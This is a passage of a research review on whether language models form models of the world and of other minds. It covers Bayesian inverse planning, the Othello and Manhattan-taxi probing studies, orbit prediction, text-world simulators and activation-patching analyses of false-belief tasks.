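*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tests whether language models give possible events a higher probability than impossible ones. For example, a sentence about soup might end "stirred by the carrot", which is impossible but on topic, or "stirred by the astronaut", which is possible but odd. In such comparisons, six small open models from the Yi and SmolLM families gave the possible event the higher probability only 23% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. When the possible event was also on topic, they did so 69% to 79% of the time, so their probabilities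 followed topic more closely than physical possibility. However, the test measures the probability a model gives each sentence, and a model might still answer correctly if asked whether a carrot can stir soup.

Foundation models now learn from images as well, but they still don't understand a scene as well as a child does. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave people and models 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. GPT-5.5 still solved 2.4% without seeing the pictures. These models reason well about text, so the cause may be how they take in images.

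According to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve…* (2026), LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported in October 2026 that a small model with the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. This counts against relying on size, but it does not establish that text lacks the necessary information, because a different way of learning from the same text might also do better.

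### Speaking well and thinking well

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguish two abilities. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as which verb form follows a plural subject. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning, general knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

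Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. They base the distinction on evidence from the human brain. The areas that process language respond only weakly when people do arithmetic or solve logic problems. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language after brain damage, can still do sums, play chess and work out what others are thinking. Mahowald and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time had largely mastered formal competence but that their functional competence was patchy.

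The distinction explains why fluency misleads us. People who speak well can usually think well too, so we assume the same of a machine. But even if language and thought are separate in the brain, they need not be separate in a network that learned both from the same text, and Mahowald and colleagues allow that specialised parts could emerge during training. Functional competence has also improved since then. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt, but it calls the science of whether AI really reasons "far from settled".

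Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, tried to separate imitation from thought more directly. They collected 3,422 papers by 217 AI researchers and extracted from each introduction how the researcher framed a problem and set about solving it. A model then read a researcher's earlier work and had to approach a problem from the researcher's most recent topic as the researcher would. Because the topic was new, copying old methods should not have been enough.

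Three doctoral students judged 100 of GPT-5.1's attempts in each of two conditions:

| Verdict | Model saw work on earlier topics | Model saw other work on the same topic |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the researcher's thinking | 9% | 3% |
| Simple imitation of past research | 51% | 26% |
| Tried to carry over the way of thinking, but failed | 38% | 67% |
| Carried over the way of thinking | 2% | 4% |

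Gu and colleagues conclude that models can imitate a researcher's behaviour but cannot yet reliably reproduce the thinking behind it. The judges agreed with one another only moderately, and the success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often a close colleague would succeed at the same task. Published introductions are also tidied-up accounts of how people think. The result supports one part of Collins and colleagues' claim, that these systems do not simulate human cognition. It bears less on whether they can reason, since a model could solve the problem well in its own way without thinking like the researcher.

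## The case for building explicit models of the world and of minds

Joshua Tenenbaum and Vikash Mansinghka at MIT, Thomas Griffiths at Princeton and Noah Goodman at Stanford belong to a school of cognitive science whose members write down a model of the world instead of waiting for a network to learn one. For about twenty years, they and their colleagues have described human thought as inference in structured causal models. These models have separate parts for things like objects, goals and beliefs, and specify which parts influence which.

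Tenenbaum, Griffiths and Mansinghka also co-wrote the 2024 Perspective, which applies the idea to machines. In it, Collins and colleagues set out their three requirements for a thought partner. It must understand our goals, our plans, the limits of our time and memory, and our beliefs, including false ones. It must act and communicate in ways people can follow. It must also share with us an accurate picture of the world, though that picture may cover only the task at hand. Collins and colleagues argue that engineers should build for these requirements explicitly and not leave them as "emergent and potentially brittle properties" of systems trained for something else.

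Even if people think with structured models, machines may not need to. But we also need to understand the machine, which is a separate reason to build explicit models. People can read a program and correct a line of it. A network that passed every test of reasoning still wouldn't meet that need if nobody could follow how it reached its answers.

### Thinking as inference in a program

These models learn from evidence by Bayesian inference, as in the box of coins or cloth. Each hypothesis $h$ starts with a probability, called the prior. The rule multiplies it by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence $e$ would be if $h$ were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

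$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(e\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The result is called the posterior. For situations with more to them than the box, the school uses probabilistic programs, which are ordinary code with random choices in it. Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, divide a problem into a world model that generates possible situations, conditions that record what someone has observed, and a query. For the box, the whole program is short:

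```
contents = "coins" or "cloth", each with probability 0.5
rattles  = true with probability 0.8 if contents is "coins", otherwise 0.2
condition: rattles is true
query:     contents
```

The simplest way to answer the query is to run the program many times and discard every run that contradicts the condition. Out of 1,000 runs, about 500 produce a rattle, and about 400 of those have coins in the box, so the answer is 0.8, as before.

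The same method can weigh rival explanations. In one of Wong and colleagues' examples, Josh wins a tug-of-war against Lio, then against Alex, then against both together. Later a newcomer, Gabe, beats Josh. Gabe may be very strong, or Josh may have been lazy in that match. A program that models each player's strength and the chance of laziness in each match can consider both explanations and update their probabilities as more results come in.

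Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum point out in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought* that the older kinds of model don't translate into one another. For example, neither a grammar nor a network of causes can express the other. The reason to use programs instead of a simpler notation is that they can express both.

### Inferring a goal from a few steps

To apply this to other minds, the modeller first writes a program that plans. Given a goal and a map, it works out what a sensible agent would do. Inverse planning runs the inference in the other direction, from the observed actions to the goals that would make them sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, assume that agents usually take the best action but sometimes don't. In the simplest case, the probability of a step depends on the distance $d$ that would remain after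 it:

$$P(\text{step}\mid\text{goal})\propto e^{-\beta d}$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent chooses good actions. The agent chooses at random when $\beta$ is zero and almost never chooses badly when $\beta$ is high.

Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and that an agent stands three steps from goal A and three steps from goal B, which lie in opposite directions. An observer considers the goals equally likely. The agent steps towards A. If A is its goal, that step leaves 2 to go, where a step the other way would have left 4, so the probability of the step was

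$$\frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2}+e^{-4}}\approx0.88$$

If B is the goal, the distances swap and the probability was 0.12. Since the priors are equal, the posterior for A is

$$\frac{0.88\times0.5}{0.88\times0.5+0.12\times0.5}=0.88$$

A second step towards A has the same two probabilities, because the remaining distance is again 2 shorter after the better step than after the worse one. Each step towards A multiplies the odds of A by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. After two steps the odds are about 55 to 1, so the probability of A is 0.98.

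Baker and colleagues designed some of their mazes to test inverse planning against a simpler rule that would explain the cases so far nearly as well, that people want whatever they are walking towards. Sixteen people watched a dot, which the experimenters described as an alien, move around a wall with several possible goals beyond it. In some versions the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to goal B. When the alien went around the wall instead of through the gap, people thought B was less likely to be its goal than when it took the same path around a solid wall. The inverse-planning model gave the same pattern, since an alien heading for B would probably have used the gap. A rule based only on the latest movement cannot produce this effect, because the movement was the same in both cases.

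### Adding what the agent believes

Nothing in these mazes was hidden from the alien, so the model did not need to represent the alien's beliefs. To handle a case where the alien holds a false belief, the model would need one more variable for what the alien believes.

Mia stands in a long kitchen, three steps from a cupboard on her left and three steps from a table on her right. While she was out, someone moved the biscuits from the cupboard to the table, beside the coffee machine, leaving the cupboard empty. She is equally likely to want biscuits or coffee. Because she missed the move, the observer assigns a probability of 0.9 to her believing that the biscuits are still in the cupboard. Mia takes two steps towards the cupboard. The planner works as before, except that it measures the distance to where Mia *thinks* the biscuits are.

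| What Mia wants and believes | Before the walk | Probability of the two steps | After the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biscuits, which she thinks are in the cupboard | 0.45 | 0.776 | 0.98 |
| Biscuits, which she thinks are on the table | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Coffee | 0.50 | 0.014 | 0.02 |

The observer learns from two steps what she wants and that she is mistaken. A model without the belief variable would assume she knows where everything is. Her walk would then be equally hard to explain whether she wanted biscuits or coffee, so the model could infer neither her goal nor her mistake.

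Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested how people infer beliefs and desires from actions. In one animation, a hungry student leaves his office and can see a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although none appears in the scene.

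Across 73 such scenarios, the model's desire ratings correlated with the average of 16 people's at 0.91 and its belief ratings at 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A version that assumed the student always knows the truth scored 0.72 on desires and about zero on beliefs. But a rule based only on the direction of the student's movements, with ten weights tuned to people's answers, did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) and worse on desires (0.62). In a second experiment, people inferred the locations of three hidden food carts from the path of someone looking for lunch. The full model scored 0.91 and the movement rule 0.61, even with 48 tuned weights. The belief ratings alone are therefore weak evidence that people use a model of this kind. The stronger evidence is that one mechanism accounted for all three kinds of judgement, while the movement rule needed new weights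 for each.

### Why explicit structure should make reasoning robust

The explicit structure makes the model easy to adapt when the story changes. If Mia watches someone move the biscuits, the modeller changes only the probability that she thinks they are in the cupboard, from 0.9 to, say, 0.01. If she wants biscuits, the probability that her first step is towards the cupboard then falls from 0.80 to 0.13. This is the true-belief control, and the model needs no earlier example of it to handle it. Blocking the way to the table changes only the distances, and giving the cupboard a new colour changes nothing because the model does not include colour. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) had already presented the ability to make predictions for new situations and altered constraints as a strength of the approach.

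Such a model meets both conditions for robustness by construction, but only for the things it represents. In the story where Sally leaves the room and then watches through the window as Anne moves the object, a program gets Sally's belief right if it infers the belief from whether she saw the move, but wrong if it infers it from whether she was in the room. The wrong answer comes with the same confidence, and for the same reason, as one from a neural network that relies on a shortcut.

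### What it costs

Someone therefore has to choose both the variables and the numbers. The 0.9 for Mia's false belief came from outside the model. Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, call this a general gap in Bayesian models of theory of mind, which mostly take beliefs as given instead of deriving them from what a person has seen and heard, and from whom. In their example, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn. If that is all she knows, she will believe the label, but if a trusted friend has told her to ignore it, she will expect popcorn. The food-truck model works out what the student can see from his position, but it does not represent a friend's advice.

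The larger problem is the models' narrow scope. People reason about traffic jams, a colleague's mood at lunch and a basketball team without its star player, often within the same hour. A model of food trucks can't help with any of these. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) concede in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* that each of the successful Bayesian models works only within the limited scope its designers built it for.

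Computation is another difficulty. Discarding the runs that contradict the evidence works well for a single shake of the box. With ten shakes, eight that rattle and two that are silent in a particular order, only about 3 runs in 1,000 match, and each further observation lowers that share. Checking every possible situation is generally no better, since thirty unknowns with two values each allow over a billion combinations.

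Cleverer algorithms exploit a model's structure, but they also have limits. According to the textbook chapter *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, even estimating a probability to within any fixed error below 0.5 is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Always answering 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, so even a slight improvement on that guarantee is NP-hard.

In practice, modellers use approximations, often successfully. Baker and colleagues note in the 2017 paper that perfect planning under uncertainty is intractable in general, but that approximate planners can handle problems with millions of states. Collins and colleagues go further and treat limited computation as part of the psychology being modelled. People also have limited time and memory, so a good model of a person should make some of the same approximations and mistakes.

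### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks this strategy has a poor record. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he reviews 70 years of AI research and finds the same pattern in one field after another. Researchers build in their own understanding of a problem, which helps for a while. Then progress levels off, and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes their approach.

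The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision gave up hand-designed features for networks that learn their own. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to build in. His examples of those contents, "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", are close to a list of what Tenenbaum's school builds in.

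As a forecast about performance this deserves to be taken seriously, and the progress of language models since 2019 has mostly gone Sutton's way. It has less force against the demand that people be able to understand the system, because none of these contests gave marks for that. Nor did the chess program do without an explicit model. Its search ran over the rules of chess, which programmers had written in and which specify exactly what every move does. (Sutton could answer that a system can learn the rules as well.)

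Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" also doesn't clearly favour scaling on web text. Sutton wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained to predict human writing contains much of what we have discovered. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers fits the essay better.

Some of the challenge to this school now comes from its own members. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks now show abilities that researchers once took as evidence for symbols in the mind, such as combining familiar ideas in new ways and learning from a few examples. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a small model by present standards, had a grammatical structure absent from its training data. Griffiths and colleagues still use symbolic models to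 describe the problems a mind has to solve, but increasingly look to neural networks to explain how it solves them. They also report that a misspelling or a change of capitals can still lead a language model to give an unsafe answer. Their argument weakens the premise that people literally run symbolic programs, but leaves the engineering case for explicit models largely unchanged.

### Letting a foundation model write the structure

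Researchers in this school reply to Sutton that nobody has to write the models by hand any more. Wong, Grand and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a language model trained on code could translate ordinary sentences into a probabilistic program, and a separate inference procedure could then work out the answer. Wong, Collins and colleagues had a language model write a new program for each situation, containing only what seems relevant. No single model then has to cover everything, and each program stays small enough for inference to be feasible. On stories about sporting contests, combining the language model with these programs matched people's judgements better than using the same language model alone.

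The newest evidence concerns how much search is needed to find a good program. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) used 250 puzzles in which people see examples of a hidden rule that turns one list of numbers into another. An earlier system used a programming language designed for these puzzles and searched up to 500,000 programs for every new example. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had a language model propose only five, then weighted them by how well they fitted the examples and how short their descriptions were. This method predicted which rules people find hard far better than the earlier system did. The language model alone neither solved the puzzles nor resembled people.

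Matching human judgments is a different aim from reaching correct answers, however. In another experiment, a game of guessing a rule by building shapes, extra computation eventually made the model match people less well, because people don't reason that thoroughly. Results like these are more direct evidence that the approach describes human thinking than that it makes a dependable partner.

The reply answers much of Sutton's objection. Only a way of writing, scoring and running programs is still built in, which is closer to the general methods he recommends than a hand-made theory of objects and agents. But reliability now depends on the language model's choice of variables. If the model leaves out Sally's window, the inference will be coherent but wrong. A network that regularly chooses the right variables must have learned a good deal about how people form beliefs, much as proponents of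 the prediction view claim. The two sides would then disagree mainly about whether the network also uses that knowledge when it answers without writing a program.

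## What has been found inside the networks

A network's answers alone cannot show whether it uses a model of the situation, as the example of the memorised table for the box of coins or cloth showed. Researchers have therefore examined the network's internal activity, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer to make a prediction.

It is easy to confuse evidence that a network contains a fact about the world with evidence that it uses the fact or has a coherent model of the world. Researchers may be able to read a fact from the network's activity, such as which piece is on a square of a game board, even if the network does not use it. To show that it does, they have to alter the network's representation of the fact and see whether its predictions change to match. Even a network that uses many facts correctly may lack a coherent model, because its representations may contradict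 one another or be accurate only in familiar cases.

Most of the evidence comes from small networks trained on an artificial language, such as lists of moves in a game, because in these cases researchers know exactly what a correct model would contain.

### A board learned from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Working out which moves are legal therefore requires knowing the current colours of the discs.

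The network, Othello-GPT, is a small transformer, the same type of network as a language model. It received only the names of the squares played, such as C5 or D6, from a vocabulary of 60 words, with no rules and no indication that there was a board. After it was trained on 20 million random legal games, its top choice of move in new games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It had not simply memorised games, since the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings.

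To look for the board, they used probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activity $x$, here 512 numbers, and learns to predict some fact from it. The simplest kind is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each possible answer and turns the sums into probabilities:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

The probes classified each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, while a probe with an extra layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time at best. The more powerful probe might have computed the board itself from traces of the moves, so Li and colleagues also tried it on an untrained network. It was wrong about 26% of the time there, which means that the low error rate came mostly from what the trained network had learned.

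*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and it records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, whatever its colour. Linear probes with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6% of the time.

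Li and colleagues then altered the network's internal representation of the board. They adjusted the activity until the probe's reading of one square changed, let the network finish its computation, and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, and that therefore could not have arisen in the training data, reducing the errors from 2.59 to 0.06.

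Nanda and colleagues achieved the same with simple addition. They took the direction $d$ in the network's activity that their probe associates with "mine", say, and added a multiple of it at each layer:

$$x'=x+\alpha d$$

This left 0.10 errors on average. Othello-GPT therefore represents the board internally and uses that representation to choose moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

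### One method or many local rules

Othello-GPT has eight layers, too few to update the board after every move, as a person would, in a game of up to 60 moves, because each update needs the result of the one before. Researchers who later analysed the network found many rules that each cover a few squares. One unit, for example, marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when a player has just taken A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule is sometimes wrong, in which case other rules override it, and it does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as evidence of "bags of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model.

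Nanda and colleagues also found a shortcut. In the second half of the game, the network often works out the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. By then few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a rougher method may be enough. Altering the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predicted moves correctly in these endgames, so both methods seem to run in parallel.

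Vafa and colleagues also took networks already trained on Othello and trained them to output the whole board. The networks often got some discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. They had tracked the board only in as much detail as predicting legal moves required.

The researchers then gave the networks small new tasks in which the correct answer depended only on the board. A network that bases its answers on the board should give the same answer to any two lists of moves that lead to the same board. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this measure, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained one scored 0.71. Some other types of network benefited from the earlier training, but none came close to 1.

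Many local rules can still together produce a correct board, and the results on impossible boards show that the part of the network that picks legal moves works outside the training games. But learning a rule about A4 to D4 doesn't help the network with E5 to H5, so it needs enough examples of each case, and its rules may not cover an unusual combination.

### Four streets and a map of Manhattan

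Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a network has a coherent model. A small map shows why. Four streets run end to end from west to east and join five intersections, numbered 1 to 5. Every route starts at intersection 1.

| Route so far | Ends at | Can the driver go "west, west" next? | Can the driver go "east, east" next? |
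|---|---|---|---|
| east | 2 | no | yes |
| east, east | 3 | yes | yes |
| east, east, east, west | 3 | yes | yes |
| east, east, east | 4 | yes | no |

The driver can turn either way after each of these routes, so checking one turn at a time cannot show whether a network tracks the driver's position. A network that ignored the position and always allowed both turns would be right at three of the five intersections, and at 99 of 101 on a road of 100 streets.

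Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. They count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every turn in it a probability above a threshold, usually 1%. "East, east" and "east, east, east, west" both end at intersection 3, so a network with the right map must accept the same continuations after both. The *compression* score is the share of such pairs for which the network accepts the same continuations. "East" and "east, east" end at different intersections, and "west, west" is possible only after "east, east". The *distinction* score (strictly, its recall) is the share of continuations possible after only one of two routes that the network accepts after that route and rejects after the other.

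They applied the test to networks trained to predict the next turn of taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride was written as its origin and destination, followed by turns such as "N" or "SW". Separate networks were trained on shortest paths between real pick-up and drop-off points, shortest paths under varying traffic, and random walks.

| Rides in training | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction |
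|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths, varying traffic | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A probe could also read the taxi's current intersection from each network's activity more than 90% of the time. All three networks would have passed the tests previously used on Othello-GPT.

The researchers drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's rides, adding a false street only when no real one could explain a turn. The map still had streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When the researchers put errors into correct rides at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips did not explain the network's map.

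Without detours, 99% of the rides from the network trained on shortest paths were valid. That fell to 66% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, and to 6% when they replaced 10%. Detours affected the random-walk network far less. About half of its rides were still valid when the researchers overrode three quarters of its turns.

Vafa and colleagues also tried a version of the test on language models, using puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed all the seats. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it usually judged further clues differently depending on which set it had been given, and its compression score was only 0.21. This result is for a 2023 model, and the clues were in words, so a change of wording can alter the answer without any change in the underlying world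 model.

### A good map and a poor sense of position

The impossible map came from the random-walk network's rides, but the network's internal activity contained information about the actual intersections and the streets connecting them. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a distinct direction in the activity for almost every intersection. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new rides. Given the activity at an intersection and a legal turn, a probe identified the correct next intersection 89% of the time.

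To test whether the network uses this map, they also changed the taxi's position on it. When the taxi was one turn from its destination, they subtracted the direction for the taxi's current intersection and added the one for another intersection that was also one turn away, but on a different side. In 93% of 200 trials, the network made the turn that was right for the new position. Adding directions for random intersections worked 8% of the time. A separate signal, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, records the bearing of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

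The failures came from how the network stores the map. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in activity that is only 1,600 numbers wide, so the directions overlap. If the signal for the true intersection weakens, the signal for a similar one can become stronger, and the network then chooses a turn that is legal at that other intersection. This happens mostly when a ride has already taken at least 60 turns and its destination is still at least 20 turns away. Such positions made up 0.1% of training positions and 5.4% of test positions.

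The network often recovers because it stores intersections with the same legal turns close together. Confusing two of them does no immediate harm, and the record of recent positions can then correct the error. Grouping positions by their legal moves, which looked like a sign of shallow learning in Othello, also makes the network more reliable here.

To confirm the diagnosis, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every turn. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Since this fixed only some of the failures, weak position signals may not be the whole explanation. But they also examined 94 pairs of routes that had failed the compression test, and in every pair the network's activity showed the correct intersection at the end of both routes. The failures arose later, on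 the difficult continuations.

So the random-walk network does have a faithful map, and Vafa and colleagues were wrong to infer from its rides that it did not. But it still gets lost on unfamiliar rides, so it is not robust. The evidence supports Vafa and colleagues' conclusion about the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of the intersections in those networks, and almost no ride with frequent detours reached its destination.

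The difference lies largely in the training data. People's trips follow the same sensible routes and miss much of what random walks cover. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where the network trained on random games passed their test and coped with forced moves, while the one trained on championship games failed at both. The championship network was trained on far fewer games, so quantity may explain its failure. Quantity explains less in the taxi study, where the network trained on varying traffic had ten times as many rides as the one trained on plain shortest paths but scored no better on compression.

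People write with a purpose, so web text resembles the championship games and taxi trips more than the random walks. If the pattern carries over to language, networks should have the poorest models of things people rarely have reason to describe.

### Planets without gravity

A network could also have a coherent model that is different from the one the researchers are looking for. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton explained them by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

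$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law. They trained one on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force on each planet. If it had learned Newton's law, those few examples should have been enough.

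The model predicted forces poorly. The researchers ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, and it returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not include distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program found Newton's law every time.

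Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the format of the network's input. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It learned this imperfectly, and without reliable distances it could hardly have found a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to them during training so that small errors would not build up.

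What the network learned then depended on how many earlier positions it was given. With 100, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force only roughly. With two, the reverse was true. The network given 100 positions made better predictions.

Finding the force in the network with two positions is less impressive than it sounds. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, and for a planet of mass 1, Newton's law gives the next position as approximately

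$$\vec r_{i+1}\approx 2\vec r_i-\vec r_{i-1}+\vec F\,\Delta t^2$$

Any system that holds the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next one therefore already contains both components of the force, and a linear probe can recover them just by adding and subtracting. Such a match follows almost trivially from the task. Liu and colleagues did not alter the force encoded in the network to see whether its predictions changed, or test the network under a different law of gravity.

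The elliptical network is more interesting for the prediction view. It had a coherent model, which Vafa and colleagues' test would have missed because they were looking for Newton's. Training for accurate prediction favoured this model even though it is only at the level of Mitchell's orrery. An ellipse fitted to past positions cannot be used to predict what would happen if the Sun were heavier.

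### Predicting how a text world responds

None of these networks learned from human language. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models on five text-only environments. The model is given what has happened so far and an action, such as opening a drawer, and has to write the environment's reply. The table shows how often the reply was exactly right for a general model given either no examples or three examples, and for a much smaller model trained on recorded episodes.

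| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| Science experiments | 57% | 73% | 98.6% |
| Text adventures | 18% | 49% | 71% |
| Online shop | 59% | 57% | 79% |
| Software tools | 0% | 0% | 49% |

The scores without examples understate what the models had learned from text, because a correct reply counts as wrong if its wording differs from the expected answer. GPT-5's score on science experiments rose from 13% to 49% with three examples, which probably taught it more about the expected format than about science.

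Small errors might still build up over a long episode. To check this, Li and colleagues let AI agents carry out whole tasks inside the simulated environment and then replayed the same actions in the real one. They divided the success rate of the replays by the agents' ordinary success rate:

$$\text{consistency ratio}=\frac{\text{success when replaying simulated episodes}}{\text{success in the real environment}}$$

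With the Qwen model as the simulator, the average ratio was 0.96 for household tasks, 0.91 for science experiments and 0.92 for text adventures, but only 0.67 for the online shop, where no model can predict what is in stock. For the GPT-4o agent, the ratio in the shop was 0.56, but rose to nearly 1 when the simulation started from real search results.

The simulator also performed well in household layouts and types of room that were new to it. It did worse with unfamiliar behaviour. A simulator trained only on GPT-4o's episodes of science experiments had a ratio of 0.49 for GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent that takes stranger actions. Training on the same number of episodes, drawn from four agents, raised the ratio to 0.81. As with the taxis, the network needed experience of actions that a sensible agent would not take.

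These results show that a language model can become a good simulator of a small, rule-governed world, but not that it learned to do so from web text, because the further training used at least 40,000 episodes per environment. The household and science simulators also received a full description of the starting state. Li and colleagues did not look inside the models, and their ratio measures only whether the task succeeded, so a simulation could score 1 even if it were wrong about everything that did not matter to the task.

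### A belief that has parted from the world

Looking inside a network for a model of other minds is harder, because researchers have not agreed on what such a model should contain. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied the narrower question of how a language model gets a false-belief story right. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 48 layers. Each layer has 40 attention heads, which fetch information from earlier tokens.

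Their method is activation patching. They run the model on a source story and save one attention head's output at the last token. Then they run it on a target story, replace that head's output with the saved one, and see whether the answer changes. The stories come in matched pairs. In one set, a food truck moves between Elm Avenue and Juniper Lane, Alice either sees the move or misses it, and the model has to say where she would go to find the truck.

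| What differs between the stories | Source story | Target story | Answer if the head carries "her belief is out of date" | Answer if the head carries the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether she saw the move | Juniper to Elm, Alice misses it (answer: Juniper) | Elm to Juniper, Alice sees it (answer: Juniper) | changes to Elm | stays Juniper |
| Only the location | Juniper to Elm, Alice misses it (answer: Juniper) | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (answer: Elm) | stays Elm | changes to Juniper |

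Patching one head rarely changes the model's answer, so Sahin and colleagues measured how far it shifted the logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. Suppose that in the target story where Alice sees the move, the logits are 18 for Juniper and 12 for Elm before patching, and 15 and 14 after. Elm's logit minus Juniper's has risen from −6 to −1, so the head has an effect of 5.

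Two largely separate groups of heads stood out. Those that registered whether the belief had diverged from the world were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that retrieved the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. When the stories differed in both the belief's status and the answer, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in the two simpler cases. The correlation between this sum and the measured effect was 0.98 across all 1,920 heads, and the same analysis of another model, Gemma-2-27B, gave 0.99.

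The researchers then replaced Alice with a photograph. A photograph taken before the truck moves still shows the old location, while one taken afterwards shows the new one. They also used short Python programs. After `b = a.copy()`, a change to the list `a` leaves `b` as it was, while after `b = a` the change appears in both. The copied list can be out of date in the same way as Alice's belief, although the program involves no beliefs.

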